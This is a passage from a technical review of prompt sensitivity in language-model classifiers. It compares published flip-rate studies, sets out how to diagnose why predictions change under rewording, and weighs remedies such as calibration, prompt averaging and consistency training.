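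The general error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, but the errors in practice were large. In tests with Llama 3.2 1B, 10,000 samples kept the error below 64 with 90% confidence, measured against an estimate from 20,000 samples. Liang and colleagues consider such errors acceptable because Φ is a squared quantity. But for a prompt exactly on the boundary, an error of 64 would give an estimated log-probability difference of 8, which would make the best reply seem about 3,000 times as likely as the next. Such an estimate can't locate a boundary, though it can distinguish very confident regions from the rest.

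The definition also needs to change for a classifier. Suppose a model replies "Above $50,000" with probability 0.4, "Below $50,000" with 0.3 and "Below 50k" with 0.3. The most probable single reply is "Above $50,000", but the model predicts "below" 60% of the time. Greedy decoding would also give "below" if "Above" and "Below" are single tokens, because it picks the most probable first token. Liang and colleagues discuss filtering out similar replies, but for a classifier, adding up the probabilities of all replies with the same label and then taking the log-odds is simpler.

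Their claim that temperature does not move the boundary is true for one-token answers, but the same example shows that it can fail for longer replies. A low temperature makes "Below" almost certain as the first word, so one of the two "below" replies becomes the most probable.

On this surface, a prompt's position depends on its entire text, including the template, so rewording the income question moves the respondent to another point while the surface stays fixed. On the income grid, the respondent stays in the same cell and the boundary moves. The same predictions flip in both descriptions. The grid is more practical for a classifier because it separates the facts about the person from the wording of the prompt.

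## Comparing a result with published tests of stability

If a developer runs two wordings of the income prompt and 6% of respondents get a different label, published results can help show whether 6% is high, but only if they measure the same thing. Some studies report how far an overall score moves, and others count an input as unstable if any of several variants changes its label. Neither figure is comparable with a 6% disagreement between two prompts. The test cases also matter, because almost any model will look stable on obvious ones.

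### Tasks with one correct label

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on sorting 12,633 social-media texts in five languages into joy, sadness, anger or fear. Two are general language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the small open model Qwen3.5-2B. Jev, OpenAI Decisions (which runs on GPT-6 Luna) and the small open model Strands Decider 2B are decision models, which receive a question with a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option instead of text. The researchers left out texts that annotators had labelled with more than one of the four emotions, which removed some of the ambiguous cases.

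Each system answered four versions of the question, which listed the emotions in different orders. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. A class has a high F1 score if the model finds most of the texts that belong to it and includes few that don't. The table shows how much macro-F1 varied between prompts, averaged over ten datasets.

| System | Mean macro-F1 | Standard deviation across four prompts |
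|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.708 | 0.008 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 0.707 | 0.009 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.706 | 0.013 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 0.669 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.571 | 0.073 |

With four prompts, the gap between the best and worst prompts is roughly twice the standard deviation, so it is about 0.03 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.15 for Qwen3.5-2B. On one set of 163 Italian comments, Qwen's gap reached 0.31.

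These scores are stable, but that does not show that individual labels are stable. Piccolo and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna's four prompts a second time, about ten days later, and 4.6% of its answers changed. The standard deviation of macro-F1 between runs of the same prompt was still only 0.009, because the changes largely cancelled out. Most of the changes were probably ordinary noise, since one dataset happened to contain every text twice and GPT-6 Luna labelled the two copies differently 4.0% of the time. On average, single runs of two different prompts disagree at least as often as two runs of the same prompt. Two of these wordings must therefore give different labels to at least about 4% of the texts, and the macro-F1 scores can't show how much higher the true rate is. Jev's noise floor was lower, at 1.1%.

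The four questions also differ slightly in meaning. One is about the writer's emotional state, while the others are about the text itself. A sarcastic message can express joy even though its writer is angry, so some of the variation may be justified. Because wording and option order changed together, the scores don't show the effect of each separately.

Qwen3.5-2B favoured the first option, choosing it in about 36% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if order made no difference. Some of its instability came from using Italian instructions for all texts. When the instructions matched the language of the German, Spanish and French texts, the standard deviation on those datasets fell from 0.075 to 0.036. Comparing the probabilities of the four labels instead of reading the written answer did not reduce the instability, so it is not the kind of scoring artefact that Hua and colleagues described.

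Medical exam questions also have one correct answer each, but the available study is weak. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 questions per condition. GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses was 99.2% with the original questions, 96.1% after word substitutions and 94.2% after changes in sentence structure. The definition of this rate refers to valid responses, but in a worked example a reply fails because its diagnosis is wrong, so it is unclear whether "valid" means correct. The other measures are mostly similarity scores, which don't show how many answers changed. None of these numbers can be compared with a flip rate. Some of the word substitutions were also faulty, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope".

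### Verdicts of judge models

Judge models are a better comparison for a classifier because they choose from a short list of labels. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks, with 880 items in total. For each item, it gave the judge two wordings of the instruction and ran each wording twice. One pair is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

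The measure is the agreement between repeated runs of one instruction minus the agreement between runs of the two instructions. For a task with two answers, this estimates (p − q)², the noise-corrected disagreement derived earlier. A developer with repeated runs of both prompts can therefore compare results directly. The table leaves out judges whose repeated runs agreed less than 90% of the time.

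| Task | Possible answers | Average agreement lost to rewording | Range over judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two passages is more relevant | 2 | 3.4 points | −0.8 to 11.4 |
| Which of two replies is better | 2 | 4.5 points | 0.0 to 13.1 |
| Whether a statement is correct | 2 | 5.7 points | 1.2 to 14.0 |
| How coherent a summary is | 5 | 18.1 points | 6.2 to 33.2 |

The order of the tasks fits the idea that wording matters least when cases are clear. In each relevance item, human assessors had graded one passage fully relevant and rejected the other. The coherence ratings are much less clear-cut. Their reference labels are rounded averages of three experts' ratings, and only 6 of the 25 judges matched those labels at least 40% of the time.

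However, ratings can differ in more ways on a five-point scale than on a two-class one. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points, so about three-fifths of it came from using five ratings instead of two. Most of the changed ratings moved by only one point. The 7.4-point loss is therefore the better comparison for a developer with a two-class task.

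The averages are less certain than 25 judges might suggest, because seven of the judges come from one company and may share the same weaknesses. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show a loss of more than two points, their threshold for a meaningful effect, only for coherence and factual statements. No one independently checked that the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs mean the same thing. Results from the second judge in the study by Faghih and colleagues showed that faulty pairs can account for much of a stable model's measured inconsistency.

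The decoding method also has to match. Suppose a rewording raises a respondent's log-odds from −0.2 to 0.2. With greedy decoding, the label flips every time, so this respondent adds 1 to the count. At temperature 1, P(above) rises from 0.45 to 0.55, and the noise-corrected disagreement is 0.1², or 0.01, which is a hundred times smaller even though the model and the effect of the wording are the same.

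Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both through the ordinary programming interface at temperature 0 and through an agent harness, software that runs a model as an agent. The harness sent the items in batches of 50 and offered no control over temperature. On coherence, agreement between repeated runs fell from 99.8% to 68.4% in the harness, while the loss due to rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points. The added noise between runs may have hidden part of the effect of rewording. Nearly all the other results in the study come from temperature 0, so they are a poor standard of comparison for a classifier that samples its answers.

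### Questions without a correct answer

Opinion questions have no factual answer that could keep a model's replies consistent. *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases. The models had to reply "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at temperature 0. On average, about 91% of DeepSeek Reasoner's answers matched the majority answer for the question. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were close behind, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were lower.

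Answers that match the majority 91% of the time differ from it 9% of the time. This corresponds to a pairwise disagreement of between 12% and 18%, depending on how the five answers split between the three labels. This range is the one to compare with the developer's 6%.

Correcting agreement for chance separates the models much more clearly. Cohen's kappa, a two-rater relative of the Fleiss' kappa used earlier, measures this corrected agreement between answers to the original questions and answers to the paraphrases. It was 0.64 to 0.67 for the three more consistent models and 0.31 for the other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These two may each have repeated one answer for most questions, which would raise the agreement expected by chance and so lower kappa. They also agreed with each other 93% of the time, which fits this explanation.

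Some of the changed answers were probably reasonable. The paper prints only one set of paraphrases, which starts by asking whether higher education should be free for students. One paraphrase asks whether governments should eliminate tuition fees, and another asks whether it would be fair to "make university education accessible without financial burden". Someone who prefers grants for poorer students could answer no to eliminating fees and yes to removing the financial burden. A single author checked all 1,000 paraphrases, so others may also differ in meaning, and the rates for opinions are best treated as upper estimates of the effect of wording.

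Li and colleagues studied rescue choices that are difficult because priorities compete. In one prompt, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model has to choose which to deal with first. Nine models answered each of 285 such prompts four times, at their lowest reasoning setting. The table shows how often the four answers included both choices. In the control prompts, a sturdy object replaces the person or animal.

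| Model | Both choices, person or animal against object | Both choices, two objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69% | 0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75% | 30% |

There were only ten control prompts, but the contrast for Qwen3.5-27B is too large to be due to chance. A model's answers can be almost perfectly repeatable on a simple comparison but very noisy when protecting a living being conflicts with preventing damage.

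These figures measure noise, since the wording stayed the same. For MiniMax M3, they imply that two runs of the same prompt disagree between 38% and 50% of the time. The range depends on how the four answers split, because half of the pairs disagree if three answers agree, and two-thirds disagree if the answers split evenly. A developer who tried two wordings once each on such prompts would see the answer flip about that often even if the wording made no difference.

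Li and colleagues changed the option labels and the order of the criteria between Jev's four requests for each prompt. Jev still made the same choice all four times on 90% of the prompts.

### Borderline and clear cases in one study

Comparing different studies can't isolate the effect of borderline cases, because the studies also use different models and tasks. Rhodes compared borderline and clear cases within a single task. In that task, a model labels each predicate, a single condition that a rule imposes, as "decidable" if a fixed procedure can check it without interpretation, and as "judgment" otherwise. For example, "the company keeps its logs for 24 months" is decidable, while "the disclosure is adequate" requires judgment.

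In the first of the design's three steps, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each labelled the predicates at temperature 0. Predicates on which all four agreed became the clear controls, and the rest became the borderline group. About 65% of the predicates from the EU AI Act were borderline, compared with 23% of the artificial ones Rhodes constructed.

Second, Rhodes made two sets of variants. For one, Claude Haiku paraphrased 134 borderline and 48 clear predicates and checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning. For the other, code placed neutral text around 172 borderline and 60 clear predicates.

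Third, the models labelled the variants. A predicate counted as unstable if the model contradicted its own label.

| Model | Paraphrases: borderline | Paraphrases: clear | Code-made templates: borderline | Code-made templates: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 28% | 6% | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 8% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 10% | 20% | 27% |

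Opus was far less stable on borderline predicates with both kinds of variant. For GPT-4o, the difference under paraphrases, 15% against 8%, could easily be chance, and a developer who tested only with paraphrases would have called the model stable. Under the templates, however, it changed 44% of its borderline labels. Sonnet, by contrast, showed a clear difference under paraphrases and almost none under templates. Testing with one kind of variant can therefore miss instability that another kind reveals, and developers can't tell in advance which kind a given model will fail on.

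Rhodes attributes GPT-4o's apparent stability to its strong preference for one label. GPT-4o labeled only 18% of the predicates from regulatory texts "decidable", and a model that nearly always answers "judgment" has little room to be inconsistent. The added text seems to have disrupted this preference. If so, most of the flips should go from "judgment" to "decidable", which a developer could check by counting the flips in each direction.

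Noise is unlikely to explain the 44%. When Rhodes repeated the original labelling months later, 2.8% of GPT-4o's labels changed, along with 1.0% of Opus's and 0.6% of Llama's. About 39% of the predicates from rules and policies were borderline, so even if all of GPT-4o's changes fell on those, only about 7% of the borderline labels would have changed. Testing several variants makes at least one chance flip more likely, but probably not enough to reach 44%.

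However, the grouping counts a predicate as clear if four models agree on it, even if it lies close to a model's own boundary. This could be why Llama flipped more often on clear predicates than on borderline ones under the templates, although with only 60 clear predicates the difference may also be chance. Selection probably also exaggerates the contrast between the groups a little. If a predicate became borderline because one model's original label was a fluke, that model is likely to label it differently later.

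These percentages don't measure the same thing as the developer's 6%. They count a predicate if any variant changed its label, and the variants reworded the input or added text around it, while the developer reworded the task. Another of Rhodes's experiments, which is closer to the developer's, restated the definition of "decidable" as a procedure, left the predicates alone, and compared each model's new labels with its old ones. Between 6.6% and 16.3% of the labels changed, depending on the model. The share of predicates on which the four models disagreed changed little and in no consistent direction, so checking only whether the models agreed with each other would have missed most of the label changes.

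### The mix of cases

Rhodes's results also show that two valid tests of the same model can give very different flip rates if their shares of borderline cases differ. Under the code-made templates, Opus's flip rate was 33% on borderline cases and 5% on clear ones. At those rates, the overall flip rate would be about 8% (0.1 × 33 + 0.9 × 5) in a test set where 10% of the cases are borderline, and about 22% where 60% are.

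The same applies to the income task. A sample that follows the US population contains many people whose outcome is hard to predict from their age and education, while a sample of teenagers and middle-aged doctors contains hardly any. The developer should therefore report flips separately for inputs near the boundary, such as those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 under the original prompt, and for all others. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the developer can identify borderline cases by checking where several models disagree, as Rhodes did. Mayne and colleagues' map of the income task suggests that most flips will occur near the boundary. A high flip rate among the other inputs would be more worrying than the same rate near the boundary.

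### Model size and age

Larger models are not reliably more stable, although very small ones often do badly. In the emotion study, the standard deviation across prompts was 0.073 for Qwen3.5-2B and about 0.025 for Qwen3.5-4B, which has twice as many parameters. But Strands Decider 2B, built from the same base model as Qwen3.5-2B and trained partly to imitate the 4B model, reached 0.012. Specialised training can therefore improve a small model's stability more than doubling its size does.

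Among somewhat larger models, the advantage of size disappears. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Rewording lowered agreement by 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points on factual statements, and by 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 points on relevance. Size did reduce noise. On coherence, repeated runs of the smallest model agreed 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the largest. Since noise can hide the effect of wording, the smaller models may be more sensitive to wording than they appear.

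Alhetelah and Ahmad go further and conclude that training for alignment and reasoning matters more than size. Their data can't show this, because the developers of four of their five models haven't disclosed how large the models are.

Newer models are not always more stable. Of the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most stable and Llama 4 Scout the least, although both are fairly recent. Results for an old model are still a poor guide to its successor, so the comparison should include at least one model close in age and size to the developer's own.

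### Matching the measure

Most of these studies can serve as a yardstick if the developer calculates the same statistic from their own grid of labels.

| Study | What it reports | What to calculate for a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Piccolo and colleagues | Standard deviation of macro-F1 over four prompts | The same, using true labels |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Agreement lost between two wordings, after subtracting noise | Pairwise disagreement minus the average noise floor, at temperature 0 |
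| Alhetelah and Ahmad | Share of answers that match the majority of five paraphrases | 1 minus the departure from the majority, with five variants |
| Li and colleagues | Share of prompts with the same choice in four runs | 1 minus the share with any flip, in four runs of one prompt |
| Rhodes, variants of the input | Share of inputs with any contradiction | Share with any flip, with the same number of variants |
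| Rhodes, restated definition | Share of labels changed by one rewording of the task | Pairwise disagreement between two prompts |

The closest match to the developer's example is the judges' task of deciding whether a statement is correct, because it has two possible answers and only the instruction is reworded. If repeated runs of each income prompt disagree 1% of the time, the wording accounts for 5 of the 6 percentage points. The average judge lost 5.7 points, so the developer's result is ordinary. It would be less reassuring if the sample contained few borderline respondents, since the judges lost only 3.4 points on the relevance task, where the cases were clearest.

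A small difference from a published figure usually means little. With 250 inputs, the 95% interval around a disagreement rate of 6% runs from about 3% to 9%. Bellibatlu and colleagues had at most 250 items per task, and 36 of their 87 usable results were too imprecise to detect an effect of the size observed. A developer with a similar sample can distinguish a disagreement rate of 6% from 20%, but not from 4%.

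## Finding out why a prediction changed, and making it stable

How to fix a changed prediction depends on why it changed. Clarifying an ambiguous question won't help if the model tends to pick whichever option comes first. Before looking for a cause, the developer should rerun the original and reworded prompts and read the replies, to rule out chance and parsing errors.

### Telling the causes apart

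In this invented example, the numbers are the log-odds of "above" under the original prompt and two variants.

| Respondent | Original | Reworded opening | "Earnings" instead of "income" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22, high school | −2.0 | −2.5 | −2.1 |
| 34, bachelor's degree | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50, master's degree | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 78, bachelor's degree | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.4 |

A sensible first check is how far each case was from the decision boundary. The reworded opening flips only the 34-year-old, who was closest to the boundary. Distance explains who flipped, but not why the log-odds moved. If a variant typically moves the log-odds by 0.5 and every flipped case was within 0.5 of zero, the individual flips don't need separate explanations, but the 78-year-old's drop of 2.0 does.

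The developer next checks whether the option labels or their positions caused the change by asking the question four times, with "above" first or second and labeled A or B. Suppose the log-odds of "above" are 0.9 (first, A), 0.7 (first, B), −0.1 (second, A) and −0.3 (second, B). The average is 0.3. Being first adds 0.5 and being second subtracts 0.5, while the letter A adds only 0.1. Position caused this flip, and without its effect the model would weakly favor "above".

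To check whether a template shifted everyone's log-odds by the same amount, the developer subtracts each person's original log-odds from the new ones. The reworded opening lowers all four people's log-odds by 0.5, so adding 0.5 back removes the flip. In real data the differences will vary, so the developer subtracts the average difference from the new log-odds and counts the flips that remain.

The last column shows how predictions change when the model interprets the task differently under the two prompts. The predictions for three respondents barely change, but the prediction for the one who probably has a pension instead of earnings changes a lot. The developer should check what the respondents with the largest changes have in common, then define the ambiguous term the same way in both prompts. If the gap closes, the difference in interpretation caused it. Vague task descriptions make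 such gaps more likely.

Often the differences follow no pattern, because a template suits some inputs and not others. Sadrieh attributed an average of 54% of example-level variability to such pairings of template and input. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, the share was only 15%, because a few templates did badly on almost every example. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it was over 70%. Correcting or dropping a bad template can therefore help on HellaSwag but hardly on WiC.

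### A bound on the change in log-probability

Some researchers look for causes inside the model. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the log-probability of the answer as a function of the hidden state h. If two prompts have hidden states that differ by Δh, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

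change in log-probability ≈ gradient · Δh

where the gradient lists how fast the log-probability changes with each number in h. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this product is at most the length of the gradient times the length of Δh.

For example, a hidden state with two numbers might have a gradient of (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5. One paraphrase moves the hidden state by (1.5, −2) and another by (2, 1.5). Both movements have length 2.5, so the bound on the change in log-probability is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 for each. The first paraphrase changes the log-probability by 0.45 + 0.8 = 1.25, and the second changes it by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. A large bound therefore doesn't show that a prediction is unstable, although a small one would guarantee that it is stable.

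Liu and Chu found large bounds. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between two versions of a prompt grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, and the gradient shrank too little to compensate. They contrast this with an image classifier, whose layers move images of the same class closer together, and conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart. However, they scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1, which limits the distance between any two to 2. The language model's vectors can't have been scaled this way, since they were about 70 apart, so some of the growth may come from longer vectors rather than a greater difference between the prompts.

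The first-order argument also fails when the prompts are far apart, because the gradient describes the log-probability only near the first prompt. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a rewording flips the label by lowering the log-odds of "above" from 4 to −2. The log-probability of "above" falls by 2.11. At log-odds of 4, however, the probability is so close to 1 that the log-probability is almost flat, with a gradient of 0.018 per unit of log-odds. The expansion therefore predicts a fall of 6 × 0.018, or 0.11. The true change is almost twenty times this supposed upper bound. For a classifier, it is safer to expand the log-odds themselves, and simplest to run the second prompt.

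The bound still has some empirical support. Within each of four model families, models with a higher average bound also switched more often between right and wrong answers. Typing errors usually moved the hidden state further than stray spaces and punctuation did, and replacing a few words moved it least. The paper's main text reports larger movements for reordered text than for synonyms, but its appendix reports the opposite.

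Liu and Chu combined 12 templates with 500 questions per dataset and divided the variance in logits between the two. Templates explained more of it than questions did in all but two of the 11 models. But a template can raise all the logits equally without affecting predictions. If "above" and "below" have logits of 5 and 4 under one template and 15 and 14 under another, the log-odds are 1 both times. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, so they probably differ a lot in how likely any option letter is to come next. The finding therefore does not mean that the template affects the answer more than the question does. The models are also small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and include GPT-2.

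In a further test, Liu and Chu ran one prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with that of an equivalent prompt, and let the model continue. On school science questions, the average difference in log-probability between the prompts for Qwen1.5-4B was 2.49, a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73. This confirms that, as expected, rewording affects the prediction through the hidden states. The method is not a practical remedy because it requires running the second prompt too.

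### Interactions between words

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* looks for instability that doesn't show in the model's answer. It masks words of the question and options in every possible combination and records the log-odds of the right answer each time. It then uses these scores to calculate how much each group of words contributes beyond what its smaller parts contribute.

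On the income task, this might give log-odds of −1.0 with both facts masked, −0.6 with only the age visible, −0.2 with only the education visible and 0.8 with both visible. Age alone then contributes 0.4 and education alone 0.8. Their interaction is the remainder, 0.8 − (−1.0 + 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.6. Under another template, the four scores might be −1.0, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.8. The final score is still 0.8, but age now contributes 1.2, education 0.9 and their interaction −0.3.

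Such changes were common. The study used five templates that differed in details such as capitals and separators. When two templates led to different answers, about half of the important interactions changed sign and fewer than 7% stayed similar. Even when the answer was the same, most of these interactions either changed sign or changed in size by at least a factor of two.

The index divides the change in each interaction by the average of its two absolute sizes, then averages the results over the important interactions. Any change of sign therefore scores 2, the maximum, whether the interaction went from 0.6 to −0.3 or from 0.11 to −0.01. This helps explain why even the most stable of the 50 models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27. The least stable, Mistral-7B-v0.3, scored 1.75.

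Scores were lower with instruction training, more parameters, worked examples in the prompt (mainly the first one), and a dense architecture, which uses all of the model's parameters for every token. The improvement was mostly in interactions between few words. Interactions between many words remained the least stable, but this may partly be an artefact of how they are calculated. The interaction of ten words is calculated by adding and subtracting 1,024 scores, so independent errors of 0.01 in each would combine to give an error of about 0.3.

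### Tracing a changed answer through the layers

Causal tracing narrows down where in the model a change takes effect. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) had four open models rate their agreement with 239 policy statements on a scale from 1 to 7. They rewrote each statement in up to six ways. Four kept the meaning, for example by making the sentence passive or by changing "request" to "make a request for". The other two reversed it by adding "not" or using an opposite such as "unable".

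The rewrites that kept the meaning typically moved Gemma 3 4B's rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 points for repeated runs. "Make a request for" had the smallest effect.

To trace the change, Huang and colleagues ran the original statement and stored the model's internal values at the last position of the prompt. They then ran the rewritten statement, replaced the values of one component in one layer with the stored ones, and measured how much of the gap between the two sets of answer probabilities this closed. Replacing the whole output of a middle or late layer closed the most. Replacing only the output of the layer's attention part, which brings in information from other words, or its feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, closed much less.

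This is partly inevitable, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because a layer's output contains everything the model has computed up to that point. The method finds where an intervention is enough to restore the old answer, which need not be where the change began. They also traced the reversed statements, using only pairs where the model had correctly reversed its rating. These justified changes passed through much the same layers as the unjustified ones, so a developer can't expect to find a layer that carries only the effects of wording and switch it off.

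### Correcting for a preferred label

The remedies that need the least computation adjust the scores of an unchanged model. If a model favours the first option, averaging its log-odds over both orders of the options cancels the preference, provided the preference is equally strong in both. Other corrections estimate the preference. As Sadrieh summarises them, contextual calibration runs the prompt with an empty input such as "N/A" and corrects the model's answers so that this input favours no label. *Batch Calibration* (2023) estimates the preference from the average prediction over a batch of unlabelled inputs. If P(above) averages 0.7 over the batch, the correction subtracts ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, from every input's log-odds.

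This works if the model favours "above" because of the prompt. If the batch consists of middle-aged doctors, an average of 0.7 may be right or even too low, and the correction then introduces an error. It also moves everyone's prediction by the same amount, so it cannot undo a change in ranking.

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested batch calibration on two benchmarks with seven models that label images, or images with text, as safe or unsafe. Their main measure was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the true class. Applied to one prompt, batch calibration lowered the log loss in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Averaging the uncorrected scores of 15 prompts gave a lower loss in all 14.

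### Averaging over prompts

All 15 prompts kept the same task and labels and required the label as the first token. Even so, the standard deviation of an input's unsafe score across the prompts averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the combination. Inputs whose scores varied most were also misclassified more often. A developer could use this variation to select cases for human review, but measures of how close a score is to 0.5 did better more often.

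The average of the 15 scores had a lower log loss than the best single prompt in 13 of the 14 combinations, even though Weng and colleagues picked that prompt using the test labels. Part of the gain comes from how log loss is calculated. Suppose two prompts give an unsafe image scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20, while the average score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The loss of the average score is never higher than the prompts' mean loss, and averaging helps most when single prompts are overconfident, as these were. Most of the improvement doesn't require 15 calls. Typical sets of three prompts achieved 60% of it, and sets of seven achieved 83%.

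With labelled data, one prompt can be enough. Weng and colleagues used such data to choose a prompt together with a curve that converts its scores into better probabilities. They also fitted a similar curve to the 15-prompt average. On new cases from the same benchmark, the single prompt did better, with a mean loss of 0.546 compared with 0.566 for the average. On the other benchmark, without refitting, the average did better, at 0.651 compared with 0.680. The single prompt is therefore a good choice only if the cases it will be used on resemble the labelled ones.

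These figures measure the quality of the probabilities, not how often the predicted label flips. If an applicant's score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across independent phrasings, the average of five scores has a standard deviation of 0.2/√5, or about 0.09, so an applicant with a mean score of 0.55 can still get either label. Averaging also hides differences in meaning, since the average of an "income" score and an "earnings" score is not an estimate for either question.

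Voting on labels discards the scores behind them. *Mind Your Format* (2024) found that voting worked poorly on tasks with many classes. Combining predictions from five templates raised accuracy for every model tested, though smaller sets of templates could lower it if they included a bad one. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, voting usually did worse than using the original wording alone.

### Training for the same answer

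Averaging requires extra model calls for every prediction, while training takes a lot of computation once. The simplest approach is to train a model on many templates for each task. At each step, training calculates a gradient that indicates how to adjust each parameter. Sadrieh calculated the gradient separately for each template in Llama 3.2 1B and found that the templates conflicted. For 57% of the parameters, at least two templates gave gradients with opposite signs. Averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

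Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES resolves these conflicts one parameter at a time. It drops the smallest 20% of each template's gradient values, finds whether the positive or negative values have the greater total magnitude, and averages only the values with that sign. If three templates give one parameter 0.6, 0.3 and −0.3, ordinary averaging gives 0.2. Prompt-TIES excludes the −0.3 and gives 0.45. A second method, Prompt-DARE, drops values at random rather than dropping the smallest.

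Training used 48 datasets and testing used 11 others with unfamiliar tasks. The main measure is the variance of an example's score across the templates, counting only examples that the model solved under at least one template. Without this rule, a model that was always wrong would look stable. The table compares Prompt-TIES with training on shuffled templates, first for written answers and then for answers chosen by comparing the options' probabilities.

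| Model | Written answers, shuffled | Written answers, Prompt-TIES | Option scoring, shuffled | Option scoring, Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.114 | 0.067 | 0.165 | 0.151 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.154 | 0.149 |

For written answers, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance by 41% and 55% in the two small models, but their average performance fell by about two points and one point, respectively. The two larger models benefited little, and Qwen3 8B didn't benefit at all. Sadrieh trained the larger models by adding small adapters and suspects that the method doesn't suit adapters. With option scoring, the variance barely changed even in the small models, so Prompt-TIES is of little use to a developer who reads token probabilities.

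Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared other training methods on the same four models. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.21 under its worst template when trained on a single template throughout, and 0.36 when each batch of training examples used one template but the template changed between batches. They consider this second method the most reliable way to improve the worst case, but Sadrieh's thesis found shuffled templates better on three of the four models, so it is still unclear which schedule is best. After every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40–57% of average performance.

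Two more elaborate methods rarely did better. PPCL adds a penalty when the output probabilities differ between templates. On the two Llama models, it produced the closest agreement of any method on familiar tasks, but the advantage disappeared on new ones. It also gave Llama 3.1 8B the best average and worst-template accuracy with option scoring, a result that matters for classifiers. CoIN pulls together the hidden states of one example under different templates and pushes different examples apart. This worked where the model had already seen the answer, but barely at the end of the prompt, where the model has to choose one. When Sadrieh moved the training target to the end of the prompt, the hidden states there separated as intended, but neither accuracy nor stability improved.

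Other recent results are more encouraging. *RoParQ* (2025) trained small models to reason about paraphrased questions and reports that they became as consistent as much larger ones. It measures consistency by the standard deviation of accuracy between versions, which misses flips that cancel out. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains for robustness without labelled answers, but a model trained only for consistency may learn to give the same wrong answer to every version. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) penalises differences in feed-forward values or attention between a clean prompt and one with altered framing. Since Huang and colleagues found justified and unjustified changes in much the same layers, such a penalty could suppress both.

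### Edits that should change the answer

A classifier that ignores its input is perfectly consistent. Weng and colleagues included one that gave every image a score of 0.403, the share of unsafe images in the training data. Its calibration error was lower on average than the 15-prompt mean's on both benchmarks, and its log loss was lower for five of the seven models on the second.

Every remedy therefore needs a second test, with edits that should change the answer. Suppose a model judges whether the statement "This person's income is above $50,000" is true or false. The developer would first count how often paraphrasing the statement changes the answer, and then how often changing "is above" to "is not above" reverses it.

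| Model | Flips under paraphrases | Reverses when negated |
|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 8% | 92% |
| After remedy A | 3% | 91% |
| After remedy B | 1% | 60% |
| Always answers "true" | 0% | 0% |

Remedy B looks better than remedy A when only paraphrases are considered, but the second column shows that remedy B made the model less sensitive to the word "not".

Changing the threshold gives another test that requires no income data. For every respondent, the log-odds of "above" should not rise as the threshold goes from $20,000 to $50,000 to $200,000. This test can expose a fault in batch calibration. If P(above) averages 0.1 at the $200,000 threshold, the correction adds ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, to everyone's log-odds. Someone at −1.5 moves to 0.7, and the classifier predicts an income above $200,000. The correction has removed the effect of the higher threshold as if it were a bias toward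 "below".

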